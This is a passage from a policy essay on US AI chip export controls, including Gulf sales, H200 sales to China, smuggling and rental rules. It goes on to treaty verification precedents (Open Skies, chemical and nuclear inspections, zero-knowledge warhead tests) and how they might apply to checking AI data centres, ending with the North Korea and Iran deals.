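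*Seizure.* A host government controls the roads, the power supply and the police, so it could seize an AI data centre on its territory. No Gulf state has done so, but in 2022 Russia let its airlines keep more than 400 planes leased from foreign companies after sanctions ended the leases. The airlines kept flying the planes even though they needed Western parts. Chips would lose their relative value faster than planes, but a seizure could still involve a large amount of computing power. If a GB300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, a full one-gigawatt site would hold 1.25 million H100-equivalents. That is 7% of Stanford's figure for the world's stock, and more than Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. A site that served American models would also hold their weights. Even a loyal host could lose the site in a war, and the UAE's part in the fighting against Iran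 makes that more likely.

*Leverage over the supplier.* The promise of favourable review for MGX has attracted the most suspicion. MGX had used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with President Trump's family, for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the decision and called for the Commerce Secretary to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report. Nobody has shown that the investment influenced the rule. But the rule gives no separate reason for favouring MGX, and an alliance's other members would struggle to trust decisions by a government whose leader's family does business with the buyer.

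*Repression.* In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed ToTok, a popular Emirati messaging app, was a government spying tool. Company records linked the app to G42, and one of the app's creators denied the spying allegation. The July rule does nothing to prevent the chips from being used this way. It approves government agencies as a class, which on its face includes the police and the security services, while a state-owned hospital company has to apply. Strategic Trade Authorization can also cover goods that the United States controls for "crime control", a category meant partly to protect human rights, though other limits on exemptions still apply. The list makes sense as a defence against diversion, because an army has strong reasons to keep its chips. In the break-even rule, it lowers *q*, the chance of a leak, but does not lower *R*, the harm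 from permitted use.

An alliance could reverse this order. It could allow hospitals, universities and banks onto the list, require a licence for every security agency, and prefer data centres owned and run by a company from a member state. If the UAE refused those terms, the alliance would at least learn what the UAE wanted the chips for.

### Selling older chips to China

China can also buy American AI chips, though only older ones. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, one generation behind the GB300's, to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's export-control office, put the new policy into effect on 15 January. Until then, officials had presumed that they would refuse such sales.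 Now they consider each application if the exporter certifies, among other things, that:

- the chip is no faster than a set limit, which the H200 meets;
- American customers will not have to wait longer because of the sale;
- total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of its shipments to American customers;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment before it leaves;
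- the buyer will screen customers who use the chips remotely, and the exporter will list any such users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places;
- no prohibited military user will receive them.

The laboratory test is a good condition because it happens in the United States, before the supplier hands anything over. But the screening of remote users happens in China, where American officials have little chance of checking it.

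The volume cap is looser than it looks. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could buy 500,000, or a third of the two countries' combined total. An H200 has about the same raw speed as an H100, so those 500,000 chips would increase the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 by well over half. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported in November on documents showing that the administration had approved huge sales to Chinese companies.

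The usual argument for such sales is that they keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia and take business from Huawei. That dependence could give the United States something to withdraw later. But Huawei can't yet make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so many of the H200s would add to China's chip supply rather than replace Huawei's chips. China also intends to become self-sufficient in chips whatever the United States sells it. The dependence may therefore last only while the chips help China most.

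### How chips reach China without a licence

A smuggler typically sets up or borrows a company in a country that can buy freely, gives a false final destination, and ships the servers onward. In December 2025, on the same day that Trump announced the H200 sales, the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. At $30,000 a chip, $160 million is about 5,300 chips, or about 1% of the estimated 450,000 that smugglers took into China in 2024 and 2025.

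A larger investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that American prosecutors are looking into whether it took part in smuggling Nvidia products to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nash adds that the Commerce Department has placed restrictions on seven Asian companies.

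In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era scheme of worldwide chip licences. Chinese companies may then have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence (Quartz, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in its May 2026 guidance that these purchases had required a licence all along. Even if the law was clear, the requirement was a weak barrier because exporters could overlook it for a year.

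Together, these routes supply far more compute than the legal trade with the Gulf. Epoch AI's median estimate of compute smuggled through 2025 is equivalent to about 264,000 GB300s, more than seven times what G42's first licence allowed.

### Closing the rental route

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent American chips in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi and use them from Beijing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley, attributes this to the Commerce Department's long-held view that remote use is not an export.

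The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed that on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre starts doing so after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence. Owners or operators of data centres that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get one.

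Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold is

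12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

At 40% efficiency, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The limit should therefore make it very hard to train a frontier model in one rented data centre. It does less to prevent a renter from running a finished model or experimenting with small ones. A company could rent 700 chips from each of ten operators, and the rule counts those chips together only if the data centres are linked to work as one.

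Commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, are also exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less dangerous. But a customer can switch the same chips to training a language model, so the exemption depends on the operator knowing what its customer is doing.

The November rule addresses much of the worry about G42. It is a control on particular end users and end uses, and a place on the UAE's approved list doesn't override such controls. G42 would therefore need a licence to rent a large block of chips to a Chinese company, though enforcement would still depend on detecting unlicensed rentals.

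The rule also reintroduced restrictions by country, requiring a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and other penalties. American companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. Singapore has fairly good export controls and helped found Pax Silica, yet it faces a new obstacle only four months after the UAE got its upgrade. The Megaspeed allegations make this choice defensible, but the rule penalises Singapore partly because so much trade passes through its port.

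In the same rule, the United States formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including an export category for model weights that it had never enforced. Still, it is odd to tighten control of chips, which become outdated, while dropping a control on weights, which anyone can copy.

### Congress and the China exception

On 9 December 2026, according to The Business Times, Congress was on track to pass new chip controls within days. The House had put three bills into its final version of the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Match Act targets chip-making equipment, and the Chip Security Act is meant to track where chips are after they are sold. Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which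 Washington still allows into China case by case.

Officials already refuse by default to license Blackwell chips for China, so the ban's main effect would be to stop the president from trading the restriction away. Such a trade is plausible, since in November 2025 the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which had extended restrictions on listed companies to firms they owned. In exchange, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China suspended new export controls on rare earths. Companies can also influence restrictions, as Nvidia did in 2025 when, with White House support, it got Congress to drop a similar measure from the defence bill.

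An alliance would have the same problem with more governments involved. If each member could issue its own licences, a rival could offer one of them minerals or a large order in return for an exception.

### Naming users instead of countries

American policy now treats the same chip differently depending on who owns the buyer and where the chip will be.

| Buyer | Location of the chips | Treatment |
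|---|---|---|
| Chinese company | China | Case by case for an H200, presumed refusal for anything better |
| The same company's subsidiary | Malaysia | Presumed refusal, even for an H200, under the January rule |
| Malaysian company | Malaysia | Licence since November |
| American company | Malaysia | No licence, but the exporter reports |
| Company renting above the threshold to Chinese customers | Anywhere | Licence, case by case |

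The January rule covers only direct exports from the United States to China that meet its testing and volume conditions, so a Chinese company may find it easier to get an H200 in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. This seems perverse, because the United States would have more influence over a data centre in Malaysia, where it could press the government to inspect or close the site.

Setting conditions by end user allows deals that setting them by country would rule out. The United States could supply Microsoft's data centres in the UAE without trusting every Emirati trader, and could in principle supply a hospital while refusing the police. But officials need far more information to judge each end user. They can easily establish that a buyer is in Malaysia, but may need months to learn who controls a new company there. When officials couldn't keep up with the companies, they went back to restricting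 whole countries.

The location of a company's headquarters is a weak guide to who controls and uses its chips. If G42 moved its headquarters to Texas, it might qualify as American in the UAE, and perhaps in Singapore, with the same people in charge. The test also treats everything under one owner alike, so it may not distinguish an autocracy's health service from its secret police, since both may answer to the same ruler. An alliance would do better to license each data centre. The licence would name the owner, the operator and the customers the site may serve, and the next delivery of chips would depend on these staying the same. Licensing would be slow for thousands of small buyers, but a one-gigawatt site costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so its owners can wait a few months for a careful decision.

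## Checking that the terms are kept

A licence that names a data centre's owner, operator and customers is of little use unless someone can check that they stay the same. The inspector has to confirm this without learning the site's secrets. Barak, Glaser and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, call this a paradox in the nuclear case, because inspectors need high confidence that a warhead is real while learning nothing about it. An inspector with full access to an AI data centre could check whether it was training a forbidden model, but could also copy the weights or read the hospital records on its servers. American laboratories would face the same problem, since China would want to inspect them before accepting limits on its own.

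### Open Skies and limited sensors

In 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union open their skies to each other's aircraft. Moscow refused because it regarded the flights as spying. George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and 24 countries signed the Treaty on Open Skies in 1992. The treaty let members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's entire territory, including military bases. *The Open Skies Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) explains that the negotiators limited the sensors so that a flight could record airfields and factories but not the details of electronic equipment.

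The limits are in the text of the treaty, Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies* (2002). Cameras could have a ground resolution no better than 30 cm, which means that they could just separate two objects 30 cm apart. The limit was 50 cm for infrared scanners and 3 metres for radar. Several further rules kept the visiting side from cheating:

- Every member could take part in certifying the sensors, and could buy the same models.
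- Covers blocked the sensors on the way to and from the observation flight, and the crew could not remove them from inside the aircraft.
- The host inspected the aircraft before the flight and put its own monitors on board.
- The host could insist on supplying the aircraft itself.

Members had made 1,500 of these flights by October 2019, but the two most important members then left. The United States withdrew in November 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over Moscow, Kaliningrad and part of the Georgian border. Russia demanded that the remaining members promise in writing not to pass their pictures to the United States. Graef reports in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that 16 European states refused, and Russia left in December 2021.

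The sensor limits worked better than the politics, although some American officials worried that improved cameras would help Russia. Others pointed out that commercial satellites took sharper pictures. Inspectors of AI could also use deliberately limited sensors, such as a meter that records a building's total power use but cannot pick out individual chips. The agreement would also have to specify who receives the readings, because the UAE might accept American inspectors but not want every other member of an alliance to see their findings.

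### Managed access to chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a more intrusive check. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on the other's territory. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that blocking an inspection takes a three-quarters majority of the convention's Executive Council, so a suspected state can't do it with the support of only a few allies.

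However, the suspect state can control what the inspectors see, under a procedure called managed access. The rules, reproduced in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, let it remove papers, log off computers and cover equipment with shrouds. It can also limit chemical tests to checking whether listed chemicals are present. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that what it hides is not part of a weapons programme, perhaps by lifting a corner of a shroud.

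The state can also ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of rooms at random. This works better when more rooms contain something forbidden. Suppose inspectors choose 10 of a site's 50 rooms. If one room holds something forbidden, they have a 20% chance of finding it, but if five rooms do, their chance of finding at least one is about 69%. This is encouraging for detecting large training runs, which fill hundreds of racks, but less so for finding a copied file, which can be hidden in a single drawer.

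The timetable is less encouraging for AI. At least 12 hours before the inspectors land, the state learns which site they want to visit, and it then has up to 108 hours to let them in. It must record every vehicle that leaves in the meantime, which makes it hard to remove a chemical reactor unnoticed. But a laboratory could send its model weights elsewhere electronically in an afternoon, and the vehicle records would not show it.

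*Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), from the OPCW, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, reports that no member has requested a challenge inspection since 1997. One likely reason is that a request amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser will look foolish if inspectors find nothing. The OPCW has investigated chemical attacks in Syria and elsewhere by other means. An AI agreement would probably do better to use frequent random inspections, since no member would have to accuse another to start one.

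### How the IAEA combines its checks

Nuclear safeguards begin with bookkeeping. Operators report what they hold, and inspectors check the reports by weighing and sampling. The amount unaccounted for over a period is

opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

and should be zero apart from measurement error. At a big plant the error can be serious. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, 80 kg could disappear without showing in the books, or ten times the IAEA's significant quantity.

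The IAEA therefore adds tamper-proof seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has opened or moved a container between visits. One type of seal uses a fibre-optic cable with many cores. Closing the seal cuts some of the cores at random, so light shining through the cable makes a unique pattern. Inspectors photograph the pattern and compare it with a new photograph at the next visit. The IAEA uses about 2,000 of these seals a year.

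Accounting, seals and cameras cover only what a state has declared, and Iraq had hidden much of its weapons programme from inspectors before 1991. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit other places at short notice and test dust for traces of secret enrichment. The protocol is in force in 144 states (IAEA, 2025).

Even with this extra access, the agency rarely reaches an answer quickly. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), a reprint of an agency article, gives the results for 2024. The agency concluded that 75 of the 137 states with both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol had all their nuclear material in peaceful use. For another 61, it could vouch only for the declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had any undeclared material.

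Monitoring also needs to be continuous. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. IAEA (2025) reports that by November inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites, but that the status of the uranium still needed urgent attention. Inspectors who returned to a data centre after five months could recount the chips, but they could not find out how the chips had been used in the meantime unless a reliable device had kept recording.

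### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members negotiated from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol that would have required states to declare the laboratories most relevant to the treaty, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, rejected the draft and said no changes to the text would make it acceptable. The United States had three main objections, and the draft's supporters, including most of America's European allies, replied to each.

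*Inspectors would miss cheats.* The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a laboratory making weapons could clean its tanks before a visit or work at an undeclared site. Supporters answered that nobody expected certainty, but that declarations and visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive, and that a state caught in a false declaration would have to explain it.

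American officials feared that inspectors would learn the secrets of the country's biological defence programme and of drug companies, whose most valuable property can be a strain of microbe. Supporters pointed out that the draft included managed access, which the American chemical industry already operated under. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb as defensive research, which made some critics suspect that the government had more to hide than trade secrets.

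Opponents argued that the protocol would weaken export controls. Iran and some other members wanted it to restrict the Australia Group's controls. Supporters replied that the final draft left national export controls in place.

The first two objections, that inspectors would see too little and that they would see too much, can both be true of the same visit. An inspector could leave with a company's best strain and still not know whether the state had a weapons programme. AI carries the same risk, because someone who reads a laboratory's training code learns its methods but not whether the laboratory is running a second, secret project. Managed access only partly solves this problem. A better solution would be a measurement that reveals only what the inspector needs to know.

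### A test that reveals only a match

Physicists and computer scientists have designed such a measurement for nuclear warheads. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything more. The inspector checks whether a warhead awaiting dismantlement is identical to a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

The measuring side fires a beam of neutrons at the warhead and counts how many get through at many points behind it. These counts would amount to an X-ray of the design, so the inspector must never see them. The detectors are tubes of gel in which neutrons leave tiny bubbles, with no electronics for either side to tamper with. In Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, the procedure has nine steps, but the essential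 ones are easy to follow with some invented numbers for a single point:

1. Both sides agree that a detector should finish with 1,000 bubbles, the number it would collect with nothing in the way of the beam.
2. The host knows that a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons for 300 bubbles. It secretly preloads two detectors with 700 bubbles each.
3. The inspector decides which detector goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the one under test.
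4. Each warhead adds its 300, and the inspector counts 1,000 bubbles in both detectors.

The inspector knew in advance that the total would be 1,000, so the result reveals nothing about the warhead. The 700 must stay secret because anyone who knew it could subtract it from 1,000.

The third step prevents cheating. Suppose the host presents a fake that lets through enough neutrons for 450 bubbles. If it knew which detector would go behind the fake, it could preload that one with 550, and both totals would still be 1,000. But the host has to prepare the detectors before the inspector chooses. Half the time the fake will get the detector with 700 and finish on 1,150, while the genuine warhead finishes on 850. The totals normally vary by about √1,000, or 32, so a difference of 150 stands out. After five rounds the chance of catching the host is

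1 − (½)⁵ ≈ 0.97

which is close to the 95% that Glaser and Goldston (2015) give for five rounds.

The preload also has to vary at random. If the host put in exactly 700 bubbles every time, only the 300 from the warhead would vary, and the totals would vary by about √300, or 17, instead of √1000, or 32. An inspector who saw enough totals could calculate the secret number from their spread.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the idea on blocks of aluminium and steel instead of a real warhead. The target was about 1,200 bubbles. An arrangement identical to the reference passed, and three altered arrangements clearly failed. A fourth, with a single steel cube replaced by aluminium, gave a result that would occur by chance about once in 77 tries.

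Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, reviewed the method in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* and found two serious weaknesses. The method shows only that objects match, so an empty container would pass if the reference were also empty. Inspectors therefore need a reference they trust, perhaps a warhead they picked from a deployed missile and have watched ever since. A failed test also leaks secrets. If the neutron source broke down and added nothing, the inspector would see the 700. Philippe and colleagues regard such leaks as a deterrent to cheating, but an honest host with a badly aligned detector would reveal secrets too.

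### Which AI terms an inspector can check

An alliance offering chips or models would usually want four promises: that the chips stay in place, that nobody uses them for a training run above a limit, that no barred organisation uses them, and that nobody copies the weights. The table also lists two related promises that governments might be tempted to accept.

| Term | Best available check | Easiest way round it | Can anyone verify it now? |
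|---|---|---|---|
| Chips stay in place | Counts, seals and signal timing | Moving chips between visits | Yes, at declared sites |
| No training run above a limit | Records, power and network measurements | Splitting or disguising the run | Only in part |
| No barred end user | The operator's customer records | A front company | Only in part |
| No copied weights | Control of what leaves the site | Theft by an insider | **No** |
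| Deleted weights are gone | None | Keeping a second copy | **No** |
| No repressive use of a model that the state runs itself | None | Doing it out of sight | **No** |

### Chips stay in place

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them exactly. The 35,000 chips that the United States first licensed for G42 fill about 486 racks. An inspector can count the racks in an hour or so, but has to open them to see whether the chips inside are genuine. If someone had emptied 24 racks and the inspector opened 50 at random, the inspector would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one empty rack. With seals on the doors, the inspector would not have to reopen the same racks at every visit. The inspector should read each chip's electronic identity instead of its label, since smugglers have already replaced Nvidia's labels.

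Between visits, the alliance could check a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted computer nearby sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built in at the factory. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds is at most 400 km away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Shenzhen, about 6,000 km from Abu Dhabi, would take at least 60 milliseconds to reply to a computer in Abu Dhabi. Someone could make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but to make it seem nearer they would have to extract the key and put it in another machine.

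The technology for checking a chip's location is nearly ready. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software to estimate it, but installation was optional, so a smuggler would not install it. A chip that stops working unless it reports regularly could address this, but few buyers want hardware that a foreign company can switch off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied existed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests requiring several parties to approve any use of a check that can also serve as a means of enforcement. That would reassure a buyer somewhat, as long as one of those parties was on its side.

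G42 has proposed a more ambitious system for tracking its American chips and their use. Middle East AI News reports that the company announced it in February 2026 and that the UAE proposed such a platform to the other members of Pax Silica in June. G42's system would replace periodic audits with continuous cryptographic tracking of individual "tokens", and would run on the company's existing compliance system, which follows American cybersecurity standards. It isn't clear whether a "token" here is a piece of a model's output or a digital permit to use a chip. Tracking every piece of output would reveal far more about customers than tracking permits.

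The proposal is welcome, because few buyers volunteer for this much inspection. But a record kept by the company under inspection is only as reliable as the company. The supplier would need to hold the keys that sign the records, choose which racks to open and check them against the records without warning. The system also can't show anything about chips that were never recorded in it.

Undeclared chips are the main weakness of every method here. A site with 35,000 chips, at 2 kilowatts each, draws 70 megawatts, and satellites can see it and its cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips draws 2 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary factory, and would be much harder to find.

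### No training run above a limit

Inspectors can count the chips at a site, but the count doesn't show what the chips are used for. If each of G42's 35,000 chips does the work of 2.5 H100s at 40% efficiency, together they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. The count would be the same if the chips were used for those 33 days to answer questions from schools.

One check uses the developer's own records. In a 2023 paper the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes completely if any weight does. The developer later hands over a record of the whole run. The inspector picks some segments at random, reruns them and sees whether they produce the same fingerprints. If the developer had falsified 3% of the segments, checking 100 of them would expose it with a probability of

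1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Like the warhead test, this works because the developer has to commit before the inspector chooses. The reruns could take place on a small group of computers that both sides guard, where the inspector would see only whether the fingerprints match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists such clusters among the things researchers still have to build. The method confirms only the work the developer declared, so the inspector also needs to know that no chips were doing undeclared work.

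Measurements from outside the chips can help show whether they are being used to train a large model or to serve customers. Training makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly and work in step, which tends to show in network traffic and power use. Serving customers looks different, because each request needs only a few chips. An alliance could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, so that they could answer requests but would be very slow at training together.

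These differences are becoming less reliable. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks, which looks much like ordinary use. A developer could also divide a training run among several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats distributed training and even the definition of an AI chip as unsolved problems, and warns that it may be very hard to build checks that withstand attack by highly capable AI.

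A third approach is hardware attestation. When a computer starts, a protected part of the chip takes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with the chip's key. An outsider then compares it with the fingerprint of approved software. Nvidia's data-centre chips already do a version of this. But in 2025 an attack extracted such keys with cheap equipment, so attestation can't yet be trusted on a machine held by a hostile state. Each side would also worry about secret features in the other's chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes scanning a finished chip and comparing its layout with a published design, but this method also needs more research.

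In that work, attestation is one of six layers of checks. Two others use separate devices to monitor network traffic and physical signals such as power, and the remaining three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. It concludes that states could become confident in the results if the research succeeds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off their chips where the checks can't give enough assurance, and inspectors would confirm that the chips stayed off. Few buyers would accept that after spending a billion dollars. For now, an alliance can detect a large, careless violation at a declared site, but probably not a careful one by a government.

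Bucknall and colleagues rate verification research among the safest areas to share, so American and Chinese engineers could start working on the monitoring devices now. Weapons scientists similarly tested their instruments in the Joint Verification Experiment before the treaty took effect.

### No barred end user

Companies that rent out computing power already know who pays, where their customers connect from and how many chips they use. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report foreigners who train large models. The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies gives data-centre operators a strong reason to make similar checks.

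The checks should work best on big customers. At an assumed $3 an hour for each H200, the roughly 760 chips at that rule's threshold would cost about $20 million a year to rent. If an operator doesn't know who is paying it that much, its ignorance is probably deliberate. Auditors could take a random sample of accounts and trace the owners and payments without reading what the customers typed. The alliance could also hire people to pose as a front for a barred company and see which operators accept them as customers.

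A patient buyer can still use a front company or split its rentals among many operators. Technical checks help little, because attestation can show that a chip is running an approved medical program but not whether a doctor or a police officer is reading the answers. Once the state runs the model on its own machines, checking compliance with a ban on repressive use depends on defectors, journalists and leaked documents, and the state can arrest people who supply this evidence.

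### No copied weights

A supplier can make weights hard to steal from a data centre it runs abroad, for example by limiting how much data can leave. A service that gave 2,000 doctors 20 million answers a year, each 3,000 tokens long, would send out about 240 gigabytes of text a year at four bytes a token. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes. If the supplier capped outgoing data at 240 gigabytes a year, a thief who hid the weights in that traffic would need more than eight years to get them out, even if he used the entire allowance. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut this to about two years, by which time the model would be badly out of date.

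The cap doesn't stop a technician from carrying data out on a portable drive, so the site also needs searches at the door, locked racks, and a rule that nobody works on the servers alone. A supplier could introduce all of these measures today. They don't amount to verification, though, because a site with no recorded thefts may have had one that went undetected.

Developers can train a model to give particular answers to unusual prompts, and can sometimes recognise a stolen copy by those answers. But this requires querying the copy, and an intelligence agency would keep its copy private. The agency might also train the copy further to remove those answers.

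An alliance that hands model weights to a state should therefore not count the state's promise not to copy them as a term. If it instead places the weights in a data centre run by one of its own companies, it can set terms it can check, such as a daily limit on outgoing data and a list of people allowed into the server room.

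## Responding to a breach and ending access

Suppose an inspector opens a rack in Abu Dhabi and finds that the chips have gone. Someone has to decide what the UAE loses as a result, and the UAE will have guessed at that decision before it let anyone move them. A condition on access is enforceable only if four things are true:

- The supplier learns of a breach in time to act on it.
- It can stop the benefit.
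- Stopping the benefit costs the supplier less than the breach does.
- The recipient expects the supplier to act.

The recipient also has to believe that it will keep its access if it obeys. Let *V* be the value to it of the access still to come, and *T* what it would gain by breaking the terms. Let *d* be the chance of losing access if it breaks them, and *u* the chance of losing access undeservedly, for instance because the supplier has elected a new president. The recipient does better by complying if

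(*d* − *u*) × *V* > *T*

If *d* is 0.6 and *u* is zero, future access has to be worth about 1.7 times the gain from cheating to deter cheating. If *u* is 0.4, access has to be worth five times the gain. The same threat to end access therefore deters less cheating when the supplier is erratic.

### North Korea's frozen reactors

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze a small reactor and a plutonium plant at Yongbyon, stop building two larger reactors, let the IAEA monitor the freeze, and stay in the NPT. The United States agreed to arrange for two power reactors of a kind less useful for making bombs, with a target date of 2003, and for 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year until the first reactor was ready. Both sides promised to move towards normal relations.

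The *Agreed Framework* (1994), available in the Peace Agreements Database, set the order of the steps. North Korea had to satisfy inspectors about its past plutonium work once a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, but before the key nuclear components arrived. It would finish dismantling its own plants only when the whole project was complete. This order let the United States hold back the most sensitive parts until late in the project, but it also let North Korea keep its means of making plutonium.

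North Korea kept the plutonium freeze for eight years. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* (2022) reports that by April 2000 an American-financed project had also sealed the reactor's spent fuel in containers. The oil arrived, though the Congressional Research Service (2002) notes that its yearly cost rose from about $30 million to over $100 million and that the US government had trouble funding it. The power reactors were far behind schedule. The international consortium in charge of them poured the first concrete in August 2002, when completion was at least six years away.

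In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea over a secret programme to enrich uranium, and announced that it had admitted to having one. The consortium supplying North Korea with fuel oil suspended deliveries in November. In December North Korea said it would restart its reactor, and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of that period in 1993, when it first threatened to leave. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

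One explanation is that North Korea never intended to give up the bomb. It broke its promises by running an enrichment programme, and the CIA thought North Korea had also hidden enough plutonium from before the deal to make one or two bombs. The other is that the United States defaulted first, since the reactors were years late and President Bush had named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil". John Bolton, a senior American official who opposed the deal, later called the intelligence on enrichment "the hammer I had been looking for". Both explanations could be true, because a government that doubts its supplier may cheat in case the supplier doesn't deliver.

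The penalty did more harm than the breach, whoever was to blame. Enrichment was probably years from producing a bomb, while the sealed fuel contained enough plutonium for several. Stopping the oil gave North Korea a reason to end the freeze that kept this fuel sealed. The Bush administration could have suspended the reactor project, which North Korea wanted most, and kept supplying oil in return for the freeze while it negotiated over enrichment. The administration could object that rewarding a cheat invites more cheating, but suspending the project would still have been a penalty.

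The agreement also left the spent fuel in North Korea until the nuclear components began to arrive, and they never did. An alliance should remove the most dangerous item from the recipient early, or not count on its removal at all. Still, the deal slowed North Korea's weapons program. Thomas Hubbard, an American diplomat who helped negotiate it, estimated that without it North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003.

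### Iran and the automatic return of sanctions

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal tried to make the penalty for a breach automatic. Iran accepted limits that, according to the American ambassador to the UN, would cut its centrifuges by two thirds and its enriched uranium by 98%. In return, the Security Council would lift its sanctions, but Russia or China could veto new ones if Iran cheated.

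The solution, known as snapback, reversed the question on which the Council votes. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces the procedure:

1. Any state in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance".
2. The Council votes within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.
3. If that resolution fails, the old sanctions return after the thirtieth day.

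A veto in the second step therefore restores the sanctions instead of blocking them. The resolution protected companies from punishment for business that was legal when they did it. Both the resolution and its snapback provision were due to expire in October 2025.

Snapback was designed for a recipient that cheated, but the first major default came from a supplier. In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal, although Iran was complying. Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025), an interview with the arms-control analyst Kelsey Davenport, explains that American sanctions then ended nearly all the trade the deal had allowed. Iran had already lost most of the deal's benefits, so the threat of losing them again did little to deter it, and it began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. When the United States tried to trigger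 snapback in 2020, the Security Council's president replied that the United States was no longer a participant.

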